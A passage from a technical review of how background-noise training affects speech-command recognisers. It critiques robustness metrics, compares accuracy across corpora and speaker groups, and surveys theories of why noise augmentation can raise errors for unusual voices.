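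One of the reported R scores, for vehicle noise, is 30.41, which corresponds to the gap shrinking by an average factor of about 31. A single network could produce this average if its gap became about 1,200 times smaller, such as six points shrinking to 0.005, while the gaps of the other 39 networks stayed the same. More likely, several networks ended up with nearly equal accuracy on seen and unseen speakers, and each contributed a large number to the average. A score this large mostly reflects how close those two accuracies happened to be, and retraining the same networks from different random starting points could change it drastically.

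R also ignores which of the two accuracies is higher. Some networks may have done better on Common Voice than on the home test after clean training, which is quite possible because the Common Voice test has fewer different words. If noise training then made such a network worse on Common Voice, its two accuracies would move closer together and R would go up. Three invented networks show how these effects combine:

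| Invented network | Accuracy before (home, Common Voice) | Accuracy after (home, Common Voice) | Gap before | Gap after | Contribution to R | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 95% | 91%, 92% | 5 points | 1 point | 4.0 | −0.02 |
| B | 96%, 92% | 97%, 89% | 4 points | 8 points | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| C | 95%, 92% | 96%, 90% | 3 points | 6 points | −0.5 | −0.01 |

All three networks get worse on Common Voice. The average gap grows from four points to five, but R is (4.0 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 1.0, the score for a gap that halves. Dividing the average gap before by the average gap after and subtracting one would give −0.2.

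The signed gap, *g* = *x* − *y*, is home accuracy minus Common Voice accuracy, so it is positive when the network does better on the home test. If home accuracy rises and Common Voice accuracy falls, as happened with the best mel networks, *g* must increase. The absolute gap can then shrink only if *g* was negative to begin with, as in network A.

The gap can also shrink in two other ways. A network's accuracy could improve more on Common Voice than on its home dataset, which is what people normally mean by a narrowing gap. Or it could fall more on the home dataset than on Common Voice, which means the network has become worse at its original task. The negative F scores mean that the first pattern can't have been typical. Individual networks may have followed it, but counting them would require each network's accuracy on both datasets.

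Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, faced the same problem with image recognition and proposed two different measures. One of them, *relative robustness*, is the change in accuracy on the new test set. For the best mel networks it is 94.6% − 97.2%, or −2.6 points. It can't be inflated by two accuracies happening to be nearly equal, and its sign shows whether the intervention helped.

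The other measure, *effective robustness*, allows for the fact that a generally better model tends to do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues fit a trend through many ordinary models, predicting accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the standard one. They then check whether a modified model lies above or below that trend:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

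In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues want a useful intervention to score positively on both measures, because otherwise a change that makes a model uniformly bad could pass for robustness.

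The 40 clean-trained networks would supply the trend line for commands. Even before that line is fitted, effective robustness is fairly clearly negative for the best mel networks trained with noise. Noise training raised the best home accuracy with mel features from 97.3% to 97.9%, so an upward trend passing near the best clean-trained network would predict more than 97.2% on Common Voice. The noise-trained networks got 94.6%, so their effective robustness is below −2.6 points.

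### What changes along with the speakers

The 0.1-point and 3.3-point differences both reflect corpus shift, and the vocabulary also changes between the corpora. Neither difference measures the effect of leaving a speaker out of training, because the test speakers in both corpora are unseen.

The home test has 35 commands. The Common Voice test has 12, the digits from zero to nine plus "yes" and "no". The clips may well come from a collection of single words with exactly this vocabulary, which Common Voice (2026) distributes. Warden included some of his 35 words because they are easy to confuse with others, such as "tree", which differs from "three" by one sound. On the home test, a network can mistake either word for the other. On the Common Voice test, it can still mistake "three" for "tree", but not the reverse, because nobody says "tree". The same is true of "no" and "go".

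A test with fewer confusable words should produce fewer errors, all else being equal. The change of corpus might therefore have caused a real loss of accuracy that an easier vocabulary offset, leaving the error rates after clean training nearly identical, at 2.7% and 2.8%. Taori and colleagues avoided this problem in their image experiments by limiting the standard test to the categories that also appeared in the new one. Baranger and Maison's networks could be checked the same way, by scoring them on only the home clips that contain the 12 shared words. This would require no new training and would show how much of the difference comes from vocabulary. The objection doesn't apply to the rise from 2.8% to 5.4% on Common Voice, because both figures come from the same test set.

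The recordings also differ in other ways. Warden used software to cut each recording to its loudest second, which tends to put the word in the middle of the clip. He then paid people to type the word they heard, and removed clips where the answer didn't match. The resulting training data contains mostly well-centred, intelligible words. If the Common Voice clips have longer silences or quieter speech, errors could rise for reasons unrelated to the speakers' voices.

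The Texas Instruments collection differs even more from Google Speech Commands. *TI 46-Word* (Liberman, Amsler and colleagues, 1993) describes recordings that the company made in 1980, in a quiet enclosure, with one model of microphone. They were sampled 12,500 times per second, which captures frequencies only up to 6,250 Hz, while the 16,000 samples per second in Google Speech Commands capture frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. The top mel bands are therefore nearly empty, so the hiss in "six" or "seven" could differ from the hiss in a network's training data. The error rate on these clips was still only 0.4%, evidently because the quiet room and small vocabulary outweighed the missing frequencies. With just 16 speakers, eight men and eight women, the collection could support a rough comparison by gender but provides very little evidence about accuracy on unseen speakers in general.

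Other command recognisers have shown much larger losses from a change of corpus. In *PatchDSU*, Chernyak, Segal and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Google Speech Commands and tested it on the same command words cut from audiobooks and TED talks. Their standard network had an F1 score, which penalises missed commands and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, of 98.1 on the Google Speech Commands test, 84.3 on the audiobook commands and 78.1 on the TED commands. When the test also included unrelated words that the network should have rejected, the audiobook score fell to 73.9 and the TED score to 51.7.

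Words cut from running speech are shorter and blend into neighbouring words, so this is a harsher shift than the one to Common Voice. Chernyak and colleagues added background noise to about 80% of the training examples in each pass, but accuracy still dropped. They have no version trained without noise, so it's unclear whether the noise made the drop larger or smaller.

They also tested DSU, which randomly shifts the average and spread of the signals inside the network during training. It raised F1 from 82.6 to 86.6 on home clips with music mixed in at −5 dB. It gained less than a point on the audiobook commands and lowered F1 from 78.1 to 70.9 on the TED commands. Another method, Freq-MixStyle, did much worse than the standard network with music in the background (70.6), but it was by far the best when they trained on TED talks and tested on Google Speech Commands, with 75.0 against 51.0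 for the standard network. In this study, as in Baranger and Maison's, a network's performance with added noise was a poor predictor of its performance on a different corpus.

Google Speech Commands could support a direct test of seen against unseen speakers, because it has an average of about 40 clips per person, each labeled with an anonymous speaker code. Following the design of *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, a researcher could replace some of the training clips with other clips from the test speakers, keeping the training set the same size. Repeating this with and without noise would show whether noise training changes the accuracy gap between seen and unseen speakers.

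### Does home accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Baranger and Maison had another reason for training so many networks. In image recognition, a model's accuracy on its home test often closely predicts its accuracy on a different dataset. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted their accuracy on one dataset against another. The points mostly fell on a straight line, even when the researchers varied the amount of training data or stopped training early. If the same held for commands, a developer could choose a network by its home accuracy and expect it to be among the best elsewhere.

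R² is the usual measure of how well a line fits and is unrelated to the R score. It is the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when all points lie exactly on the line. Miller and colleagues found R² between 0.94 and 0.997 for most of their image datasets. Baranger and Maison report values of 0.71 and above 0.87 for spoken commands. The relationship therefore holds for commands too, but it seems looser, and choosing a network by home accuracy will sometimes pick the wrong one.

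The two sets of numbers are only roughly comparable. Miller and colleagues stretched both axes before fitting the line, so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. This made their lines fit substantially better. R² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. Networks that all score between 95% and 97% will give a lower R² than networks spread from 50% to 97% if the points scatter around the line by the same amount.

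The gap can be large even when the fit is close. If every network were exactly ten points less accurate on Common Voice than on the original corpus, R² would still be 1. A developer can use the line to choose among networks trained in the same way, but it may not hold for networks trained differently. It apparently doesn't hold for noise training, with which the best mel network's accuracy rose on the original corpus and fell on Common Voice.

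The pattern has exceptions even in images. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations when they tested models on images with a simple kind of random noise, and on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had between 50% and 95% accuracy on slides from the new one, where guessing would give 50%.

Earlier research on images also found a split similar to the one between noisy tests and new corpora. Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, at best weakly predicted robustness to naturally different datasets. Most methods designed to improve robustness did not help on those datasets. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of them, though some models trained on 100 times more images showed no gain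 in robustness.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that "noisy data" can reverse the positive relationship, so that models with higher home accuracy do worse elsewhere. Their noise consists of wrong labels, such as a satellite picture of an airport filed under another category. The reversal appeared when models memorised these labels and the data also contained misleading cues. When they stopped training before the models had memorised everything, the relationship stayed positive but was weaker. A clip of someone saying "stop" next to a busy road still has the correct label, so Baranger and Maison's results neither support nor contradict this theory. The loss on Common Voice needs another explanation. Perhaps the cues that survive vehicle noise are less reliable in other recordings.

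### Separating HuBERT from noise training

HuBERT features gave the lowest error rates in the experiment. Among noise-trained networks, replacing mel spectrograms with HuBERT features reduced the best error rate by 29% on the home test (from 2.1% to 1.5%) and by 63% on Common Voice (from 5.4% to 2.0%). This is a fair comparison of inputs because both sets of networks had noise training. The larger reduction on Common Voice suggests that HuBERT features are especially useful when the recordings change.

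The effect of noise training on a network that already has HuBERT features is less clear. For mel spectrograms, error rates on Common Voice are available with and without noise training. For HuBERT, the error rate is 2.0% after noise training, but Baranger and Maison's appendix has only a graph of accuracy on Common Voice by input feature after clean training, with no error rate to compare.

The missing error rate, for the clean-trained HuBERT network on Common Voice, could change the practical advice. The 2.0% measured with noise training is compatible with noise training either raising or lowering errors. If it nearly doubles them, as it does with mel spectrograms, the clean-trained rate would be about 1.0%, and a developer who expects quiet surroundings should use HuBERT without noise training. If it instead removes about a fifth of the errors, as it did for mel spectrograms on the home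 test, the clean-trained rate would be about 2.6%, and a developer should use HuBERT with noise training.

The R score is not useful here because it depends heavily on the starting point. Going from a noise-trained mel network to a noise-trained HuBERT network reduces the difference from 3.3 to 0.5 points, which gives an R of 5.6. Going from the clean-trained mel network, whose difference is 0.1 points, to the same HuBERT network gives an R of −0.8, even though the HuBERT network has a lower error rate on Common Voice than either mel network.

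Another study did fill in all four combinations, though only within Google Speech Commands. Mørk, Bovbjerg and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Robust Keyword Spotting through Self-supervised Pretraining*, took 80% of the training clips and removed the labels. They used a method called Data2Vec, in which one copy of a network receives a clip with parts hidden and learns to predict the internal outputs of a second copy that receives the whole clip. They then trained the network on the remaining 20% of the clips, with labels, and compared it with one that had only the labelled training. These are the accuracies of their smallest network:

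| Self-supervised stage | Labelled training | Clean test | 5 dB, familiar noises | 5 dB, new noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 83.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |
| None | Half the clips with noise | 80.0% | 64.8% | 64.0% |
| On clean clips | Clean | 88.7% | 62.4% | 64.3% |
| On clean clips | Half the clips with noise | 86.6% | 74.9% | 74.8% |

At 5 dB, the gains from noise training and the self-supervised stage were nearly additive. With familiar noises, noise training raised accuracy by 13.9 points without the self-supervised stage and by 12.5 points with it. The self-supervised stage added 11.5 points after clean training and 10.1 after noise training. Results with new noises were similar.

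The self-supervised stage reduced the accuracy lost to noise training on clean speech from 3.2 points to 2.1. Mørk and colleagues reduced the loss further by adding noise during the self-supervised stage as well, but only to the input of the copy that was learning, so that it had to predict the outputs for clean speech from a noisy clip. This version reached 87.6% on the clean test and 76.9% at 5 dB with familiar noises. It was within about a point of the best network on clean speech and more accurate in noise than all four networks in the table.

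Baranger and Maison's best mel network improved on the clean home test after noise training, whereas Mørk and colleagues' network got worse. This may be because Mørk and colleagues had about 17,000 labelled clips and a very small network, and their noise went down to −10 dB, compared with −5 dB in Baranger and Maison's experiment. If many of its training clips are nearly unintelligible, a small network may have less capacity left for the clear ones.

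These results make it plausible that noise training also does some harm to a network with HuBERT features, but they can't settle the Common Voice question. The self-supervised stage used clips from the same corpus as the test, with the same kinds of microphones and the same 35 words. HuBERT learned from separate recordings, and its advantage on Common Voice may depend on that. The networks with the extra stage also trained on five times as many clips, so the comparison in the table can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of speech.

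HuBERT's earlier training also complicates any claim that its features are more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) warns that a single home test can mislead when models have learned from different data. The paper plots accuracy on a new image test against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and then against accuracy on a second collection, YFCC. Some of the models learned from ImageNet and some from YFCC, so neither collection is the home test for all of them.

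The mel networks were trained only on Google Speech Commands, while the HuBERT networks also draw on HuBERT's earlier training speech. If that speech resembles Common Voice more than Google Speech Commands does, part of HuBERT's low error rate on Common Voice comes from having already learned from similar recordings. This still benefits a user who only wants the command recognised. But an error rate of 2.0% on 12 common English words is weak evidence about whether HuBERT would help as much with a third kind of recording, or with voices that are rare in its training data.

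## Why training on noise can raise errors for some speakers

Baranger and Maison do not explain why noise training nearly doubled their best mel networks' errors on Common Voice. Part of the reason may be statistical. Training a model on noisy inputs moves its predictions towards the average case, which reduces accuracy most for people far from average.

### Equal noise, unequal errors

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analyzes this effect in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by fitting a straight line. Each person has a true feature *z*, which determines the number *y* exactly. The model receives only *z* + *u*, where *u* is random noise that averages zero. The amount of noise and the rule linking *z* to *y* are the same for everyone, and the data are infinite, so a shortage of data from one group can't cause a gap. Errors can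 still differ between groups if *z* has a different distribution in each.

To see why, take *y* = *z* and measure *z* from its overall mean. A line with slope *w* then has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)² × Var(z) + w² × Var(u)

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. A slope below 1 makes predictions too timid, and a steeper slope lets more noise through into them. The best compromise is

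λ = Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

which is below 1 whenever there is noise. On average, the fitted line moves each prediction towards the overall mean by a fraction 1 − λ of the person's distance from it.

Suppose nine tenths of speakers have a mean *z* of 0, one tenth have a mean of 2, and the variance within each group is 1. The overall mean is 0.2 and the overall variance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.36. With a noise variance of 1, λ = 1.36 / 2.36 = 0.576. If these speakers later use the model without noise, each prediction misses by 0.424 times the person's distance from 0.2. The mean squared error is

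- majority: 0.424² × (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.19
- minority: 0.424² × (1 + 1.8²) ≈ 0.76

Without noise in training, both would be zero. The same arithmetic gives the errors when the test inputs are noisy too:

| Training | Test | Squared error, majority | Squared error, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0 | 0 |
| With noise | Clean | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Clean | With noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With noise | With noise | 0.52 | 1.09 |

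On the noisy test, noise training nearly halves the majority's error but slightly raises the minority's. The average over all speakers falls from 1.00 to 0.58, so a developer who looks only at the average would see a clear improvement.

Khani and Liang's theorem covers noise that is present both in training and at test, and the clean-test row adapts it to someone using a noise-trained model in a quiet room. The difference between the groups is 0.57 in both cases, because noise at test adds the same amount to each group's error. For a single feature with *y* = *z*, the theorem gives this difference as

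(1 − λ)² × |v − s × d²|

where *v* and *d* are the differences between the groups in variance and mean, and *s* is the difference in their shares of the population, all taken as minority minus majority. If the groups were equal in size and variance, squared error would be equal too, although the model would still predict too high for one group and too low for the other.

This example illustrates a mechanism and is not a measurement on speech. A voice can't be described by a single number *z*, a recogniser chooses among words, and a deep network isn't limited to one slope. The basic tendency may still carry over to speech recognition. *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models* (Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues, 2021) argues that noise training favours networks whose outputs change little near each training example. This is useful if the nearby inputs are all noisy versions of the same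 sound, but less so if they include another speaker's version of a different sound.

Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets: crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the final grade averages of 20,798 law students, and the final grades of 649 secondary school students. They added equal noise to every feature except group membership and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Overall error always rose, but the difference in squared error between groups rose only in some comparisons. It grew in the crime data, where they compared communities by race and the groups differed greatly in mean and variance. It also grew between white and non-white students in the law school data, which was 86% white, when the model had no information about race. It did not grow between men and women in either student dataset, where the groups had similar variances and sizes. The real data violate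 several of the theorem's assumptions, including linearity, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on them entirely.

A model that receives group membership as an input can fit a separate baseline for each group. In the worked example, both groups then have a squared error of 0.25 on the clean test. The drawback is that two people with identical features get different predictions because they belong to different groups.

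A related result applies to classifiers, which are closer to command recognisers. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, study a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. They prove that this shrinks the range of inputs assigned to some classes, and that noise training doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) cites their accuracies for image classes. At a low noise level, accuracy was 67% for cats, the worst class, and 92% for the best class. At a higher level, it was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. Cats do worse because their images tend to occupy compact regions surrounded by other classes. An unusual pronunciation of a word might occupy a similarly small region, but this is only an analogy, since the figures compare classes and not speakers.

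### Wrong labels are a different kind of noise

Sanyal and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data did worse on other data. This reversal depends on wrong labels in the training set. The features that determine the answer predict the correct label, so a model can reproduce a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of that example.

A linear classifier shows why this causes errors on new data. It adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose a correctly classified "yes" example has a total of 1, and memorising wrong labels has left 50 irrelevant features with a weight of 0.05 each. If each of those features is 0.5 lower in a new dataset, the total falls by 50 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25 to −0.25, and the output changes to "no".

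Sanyal and colleagues prove that such errors become likely when a model gives appreciable weight to many irrelevant features, the new data shift those features against the model's weights, and the model gets many answers right by only a small margin. More data can make this worse. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, adding examples raised accuracy on data like the training data but lowered it on the shifted data, because the number of wrong labels also grew. When the labels were correct, adding examples raised accuracy on both.

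Baranger and Maison checked whether background noise would break the relationship for commands, even though it leaves the labels correct. Instead, home accuracy predicted accuracy on noisy test clips better after noise training (R² above 0.87) than after clean training (0.71).

Very heavy noise could still have a similar effect to wrong labels. At −5 dB a short word may be inaudible, and a network can then match the label only by memorising something else, such as the noise in that clip. Baranger and Maison appear to have chosen the noise for each clip once and reused it in all 50 passes through the data, which would make memorising easier. However, they kept the version of each network that did best on validation clips, and in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, stopping before full memorisation prevented the reversal. Drawing new noise for every pass would be a simple way to test whether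 memorised noise contributes to the errors.

### When the noise gives away the answer

Background noise can mislead a network even if every label is correct. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, trained networks to tell angry, happy, sad and neutral speech apart. They gave each emotion its own background noise, from a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria. The recordings came from ten speakers, and the networks were always tested on speakers left out of training. A network trained and tested on clean speech had an accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

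| Noise level | Change to the training data | Accuracy, same noise at test | Accuracy, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | None | 82.5% | 44.2% |
| 20 dB | Noise of all other classes added | 53.3% | 52.3% |
| 10 dB | None | 94.4% | 28.2% |
| 10 dB | Noise of one random other class added | 86.8% | 37.1% |
| 10 dB | Noise of all other classes added | 44.7% | 45.8% |

Noise can't make emotions easier to hear, so the 94.4% must come mostly from recognising the backgrounds. The network used wav2vec 2.0 features, so self-supervised features did not prevent this shortcut. Adding the noise of every other class removed the shortcut, because each clip then contained all four backgrounds, but it also made the training speech much noisier. The results in the table are for the exact noise recordings. When Amiri and colleagues had to estimate the noise from pauses in the speech, a gap remained at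 10 dB (50.1% with noise, 37.9% without).

Noise-removal software did not help either. Accuracy on cleaned-up test speech ranged from 61% to 85%, still above the 59.3% for speech that never had noise added. The software evidently left traces that revealed the original background.

Baranger and Maison chose noise at random for each clip, so it could not become a clue to the word. In ordinary recordings, people use their own devices in their own rooms, so background noise can differ by speaker. If everyone says every word equally often, this noise gives no direct clue to the word, but it can still identify the speaker. A network could then use it to apply what it has learned about that person's pronunciation. This would help seen speakers, but an unseen speaker with similar background noise might get the wrong adjustment, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

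If noise differed by speaker group, it would act like the group label in Khani and Liang's regression. Suppose most speakers with a minority accent record in cafés. A speaker with that accent who records in a quiet room would then get the majority's label. In the worked example, a minority speaker's expected squared error on the clean test is 0.25 with the correct label. With the majority's label it is 1.25, which is worse than the 0.76 without any labels.

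Amiri and colleagues did not test this prediction. A researcher could test it by training one network with a single background assigned to each speaker and a second with the same backgrounds shuffled across speakers, then comparing the two on unseen speakers. Ordinary noise training might not remove the link between speaker and background. In the emotion experiment, adding the noise of one random other class left most of the shortcut in place, probably because the original background remained in every pass.

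### Rival explanations for losses on new corpora

One possible cause of the accuracy loss on Common Voice is limited capacity. A network that has to recognise words over engine noise and gunshots may have less capacity left to represent differences between speakers. If so, the loss should shrink as networks get larger. Baranger and Maison's networks had between 20,000 and 37 million parameters, so they could check this by plotting each network's accuracy loss on Common Voice against its size. Their published results don't include that comparison. However, their best mel network improved on clean home clips after noise training, and a simple shortage of capacity should have hurt it there too. *MatchboxNet* (2020) also reports that a small command network had about the same accuracy on clean Google Speech Commands clips with or without noise training.

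In *Multi-style Training for South African Call Centre Audio*, Heymans, Davel and van Heerden (2022) tested network size on audiobook speech compressed like call recordings. Doubling the network's width cut WER in noise from 29.2% to 27.7% after training without noise, but left it at about 24.5% after noise training. The extra width helped a little (24.9% to 24.3%) when they also varied speed and volume in training. These results suggest that network size did not limit accuracy when they trained with noise alone. But the test speech came from the same corpus as the training speech, with different noise, so the results don't show what would happen on a new corpus.

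Noise might instead mask fine phonetic cues. *A Phoneme-Scale Assessment of Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms* (2024) found that noise at 0 dB does the most damage to plosives such as "p" and "t", fricatives such as "s" and "f", and taps, like the quick "t" in an American "water". *Metric Learning for Phoneme Perception* (2018) describes a 1955 experiment in which people listened to consonants in random noise. The noise most easily obscured the place of articulation, the point in the mouth where a speaker forms a consonant, which separates "p" from "t" and "k".

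If these cues are often inaudible in training, a network may rely more on vowels, which vary with accent and vocal tract length. The home test speakers are also unseen, so this can explain the pattern only if the Common Voice speakers differ more from the training speakers. If this explanation is right, noise training should add errors mainly between words with similar vowels, such as "five" and "nine", and should add more of them as the training noise gets louder. Baranger and Maison don't report which words their networks confused. One of their results is slight evidence against masking. SpecAugment also hides parts of the speech, but its F score on Common Voice was 0.006, compared with −0.09 for training with both kinds of noise. Their version of SpecAugment also changed the speed of the recordings, which may have helped with new voices and offset some harm.

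A similar effect occurs in images. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on random crops of pictures in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. A tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel, so a network learns to label pictures of wheels as "car". With the strongest cropping, 83 of 1,000 classes were more than four points below their best accuracy. Ambiguous labels accounted for some of these drops, and the number fell to 37 when the researchers accepted any correct label for each picture. They found that improving accuracy on the "wheel" class required changing how cars were cropped. If "go" and "no" become hard to tell apart in noise, the equivalent would be to use milder noise on whichever word the network predicts too often.

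The recording channel, meaning the microphone, room and processing, is another possible cause. Baranger and Maison mixed separately recorded noise into finished clips, so the speech always had the sound of Google Speech Commands recordings and the noise did not. A network could learn to separate speech from noise partly by that difference, which would work less well on Common Voice. A researcher could test this by re-recording the home clips through another microphone and checking whether noise-trained networks lose more accuracy than clean-trained ones.

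*MicAugment* (2020) describes the re-recording part of such a test. A network trained on Google Speech Commands lost accuracy when the researchers played the test clips through a laptop's loudspeakers and recorded them with its microphone. Simulating the new microphone in training recovered up to 70% of the loss. The words and speakers had not changed, so the channel affects accuracy, but this doesn't show that noise training increases that effect.

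Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against that idea in *LOTUSDIS*. They recorded Thai meetings with several microphones at once, so every channel captured the same speech. They then fine-tuned a Thai version of Whisper on recordings from one type of close microphone. Its WER was 20.8% on close microphones and 79.5% on distant ones. Adding noise and simulated room echo to the training speech reduced the WER to 65.4% on distant microphones and 20.2% on close ones. If added noise made the model more dependent on its training channel, the distant WER should have risen. However, they chose the noise and echo to imitate distant microphones, and didn't test noise alone. SpecAugment, which adds no sound, did nearly as well on distant microphones, at 67.2%.

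The training data may also have contained too much noise. Baranger and Maison mixed noise into every training clip, so their noise-trained networks had no unaltered speech to learn from. *Improving Noise Robustness of an End-to-End Neural Model* (2020) reports that errors on clean speech rose with the share of altered training recordings, and rose drastically when no unaltered ones were left. But those alterations included room echo, and Baranger and Maison's best network improved on clean home clips, so a lack of clean speech can't be the whole explanation.

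Louder training noise can also raise errors on noisy test speech. In Heymans and colleagues' experiment, the development speech had noise at 5 dB. WER was 28.1% without noise training, 23.3% with training noise at 15 dB and 29.3% with training noise at 5 dB, so a badly chosen level was worse than adding no noise. The training and test noise were of different types, which makes their levels hard to compare directly.

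Noise training has reduced errors on new corpora when the noise was milder and the training speech more varied. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a recogniser with 270 million parameters on five English corpora combined. They then trained it further, giving each recording a 40% chance of added noise, at 0 to 40 dB, and a 20% chance of simulated echo. WER fell from 56.9% to 51.7% on conversations recorded at home with distant microphones, and from 22.4% to 21.5% on noisy social media videos. Neither set was in the training data. WER barely changed (13.2% to 13.3%) on Common Voice, which was one of the training corpora.

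This result fits several of the explanations, because the model was larger than the command networks, its training speech came from many channels, and most of that speech had no added noise. Including unaltered speech in training doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Domain Robust Feature Extraction for Rapid Low Resource ASR Development* (2018) describes training on the original recordings plus three altered copies of each. Errors fell by 15% when a recogniser trained on broadcast news transcribed scripted speech, but results didn't improve notably for the other pairs of corpora. For the command networks, the easiest next step would be to repeat the noise training with half the clips left clean and see how much of the accuracy loss on Common Voice remains.

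## Augmentation and rebalancing experiments scored by speaker group

Khani and Liang's analysis suggests that noise training could help most speakers while doing little for a minority. Training a recogniser with and without added noise and comparing error rates for the same speaker groups would test this. Very few researchers have published such a comparison, and there seems to be none for transcription from 2025 or 2026. Most experiments that report results by group alter the speaker's voice instead of adding background noise, or change each group's share of the training data.

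### Changing the background and changing the voice

Mixing traffic noise into a man's recording does not change his pitch, resonances, timing or accent. Simulated reverberation adds the echoes of a room, and a device impulse response imitates how a microphone boosts some frequencies and weakens others. These alterations prepare a recogniser for new places and devices. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, call noise augmentation unrelated to robustness across voices. This is true in that it does not simulate different voices, but it could still affect recognition of some voices more than others.

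The simplest way to change the voice is speed perturbation, which plays the recording faster or slower. It turns a waveform s(t) into s(βt), dividing the duration by β and multiplying every frequency by β. With β = 1.1, a three-second sentence lasts 2.7 seconds and a resonance at 500 Hz moves to 550 Hz. The usual factors of 0.9 and 1.1 cover about half the average difference between male and female resonances. Pitch and speaking rate always rise together, though, whereas children have high voices and often draw out their sounds. A developer can also change the two separately. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) explains that speed perturbation combines time stretching, which preserves pitch, with vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP), which warps the frequency axis. Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) also warps frequencies, but to make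 voices more alike instead of more varied.

Voice conversion replaces one person's voice with another's. The oral cancer study's method computes WavLM features for both speakers, then replaces each source feature with an average of the most similar target features. This one-for-one replacement leaves the original rhythm almost unchanged.

Stretching and shifting can't produce the sound substitutions of a foreign accent. Those require recordings of people with the accent, or a voice converter that draws on such recordings. *Mitigating bias against non-native accents* applied voice conversion to Dutch in 2022. Of the methods it compared, voice conversion combined with speed perturbation gave the smallest gap between native and non-native speakers. Fine-tuning and adversarial training also narrowed the gap, but they reduced accuracy for native speakers.

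### Noise training, mostly without group scores

Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under Noise*, measured the effect of noise training at ten noise levels. They fine-tuned four versions of Whisper on about 60 hours of read speech each in Javanese and Sundanese, with and without added sounds such as traffic and crowds. The test speakers were all unseen, and the test noise came from eight kinds of sound that were absent from training. These are the WERs for Whisper-large-v3:

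| Test speech | Javanese, clean training | Javanese, noise training | Sundanese, clean training | Sundanese, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.1% | 22.5% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 20 dB | 22.2% | 23.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 15 dB | 23.3% | 23.7% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 dB | 25.5% | 25.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 5 dB | 30.4% | 28.4% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| 0 dB | 41.0% | 35.2% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| −5 dB | 62.9% | 48.4% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
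| −10 dB | 98.3% | 68.5% | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| −15 dB | 122.7% | 123.8% | 100.5% | 51.0% |
| −20 dB | 119.1% | 219.1% | 107.3% | 65.1% |

Noise training began to reduce errors when the signal-to-noise ratio fell to around 5 to 10 dB. In quieter conditions it raised errors slightly, and clean-speech errors rose for all four models in both languages, by as much as 4.7 points for the smallest. The striking Javanese result came at −20 dB, where the noise has 100 times the power of the speech and nobody could expect a usable transcript.

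Pranida and colleagues did not score speakers or groups separately. They used a classifier to estimate that 57% of the speakers were women, but only to describe the data. The extra errors on clean speech could therefore be spread evenly across speakers or fall mostly on a few unusual voices. Splitting the existing transcripts by speaker would show which is the case without any new training.

The closest recent experiment with scores by speaker group tested a much simpler task than speech recognition. In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect the Spanish wake-up phrase "OK Aura". They then retrained it with various alterations, each applied to a fifth of the clips, and compared F1 scores by sex, age and accent. The alterations they compared included simulated microphones but not added noise. By their calculation, the simulated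 microphones narrowed the gap between men and women by 67%, left the age gap unchanged and widened the accent gap by 20%.

Their preferred method was to hide random frequency bands, as SpecAugment does. They report that this narrowed the gaps by 40% for sex, 84% for age and 40% for accent, but only the figure for sex agrees with the F1 scores they give for each group. Those scores imply reductions of 60% for age and 3% for accent. The age gap narrowed almost entirely because the score for the best-served group, speakers aged 21–30, fell from 99.6 to 98.8. The lowest score of any age group stayed at 98.3.

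All these gaps were small to begin with, at most 1.3 points. The test set had only 47 speakers, and the score for ages 21–30 was based on 115 clips, so one extra mistake lowers it by about 0.4 points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which alteration is fairer.

### Dutch children gained more than non-native speakers

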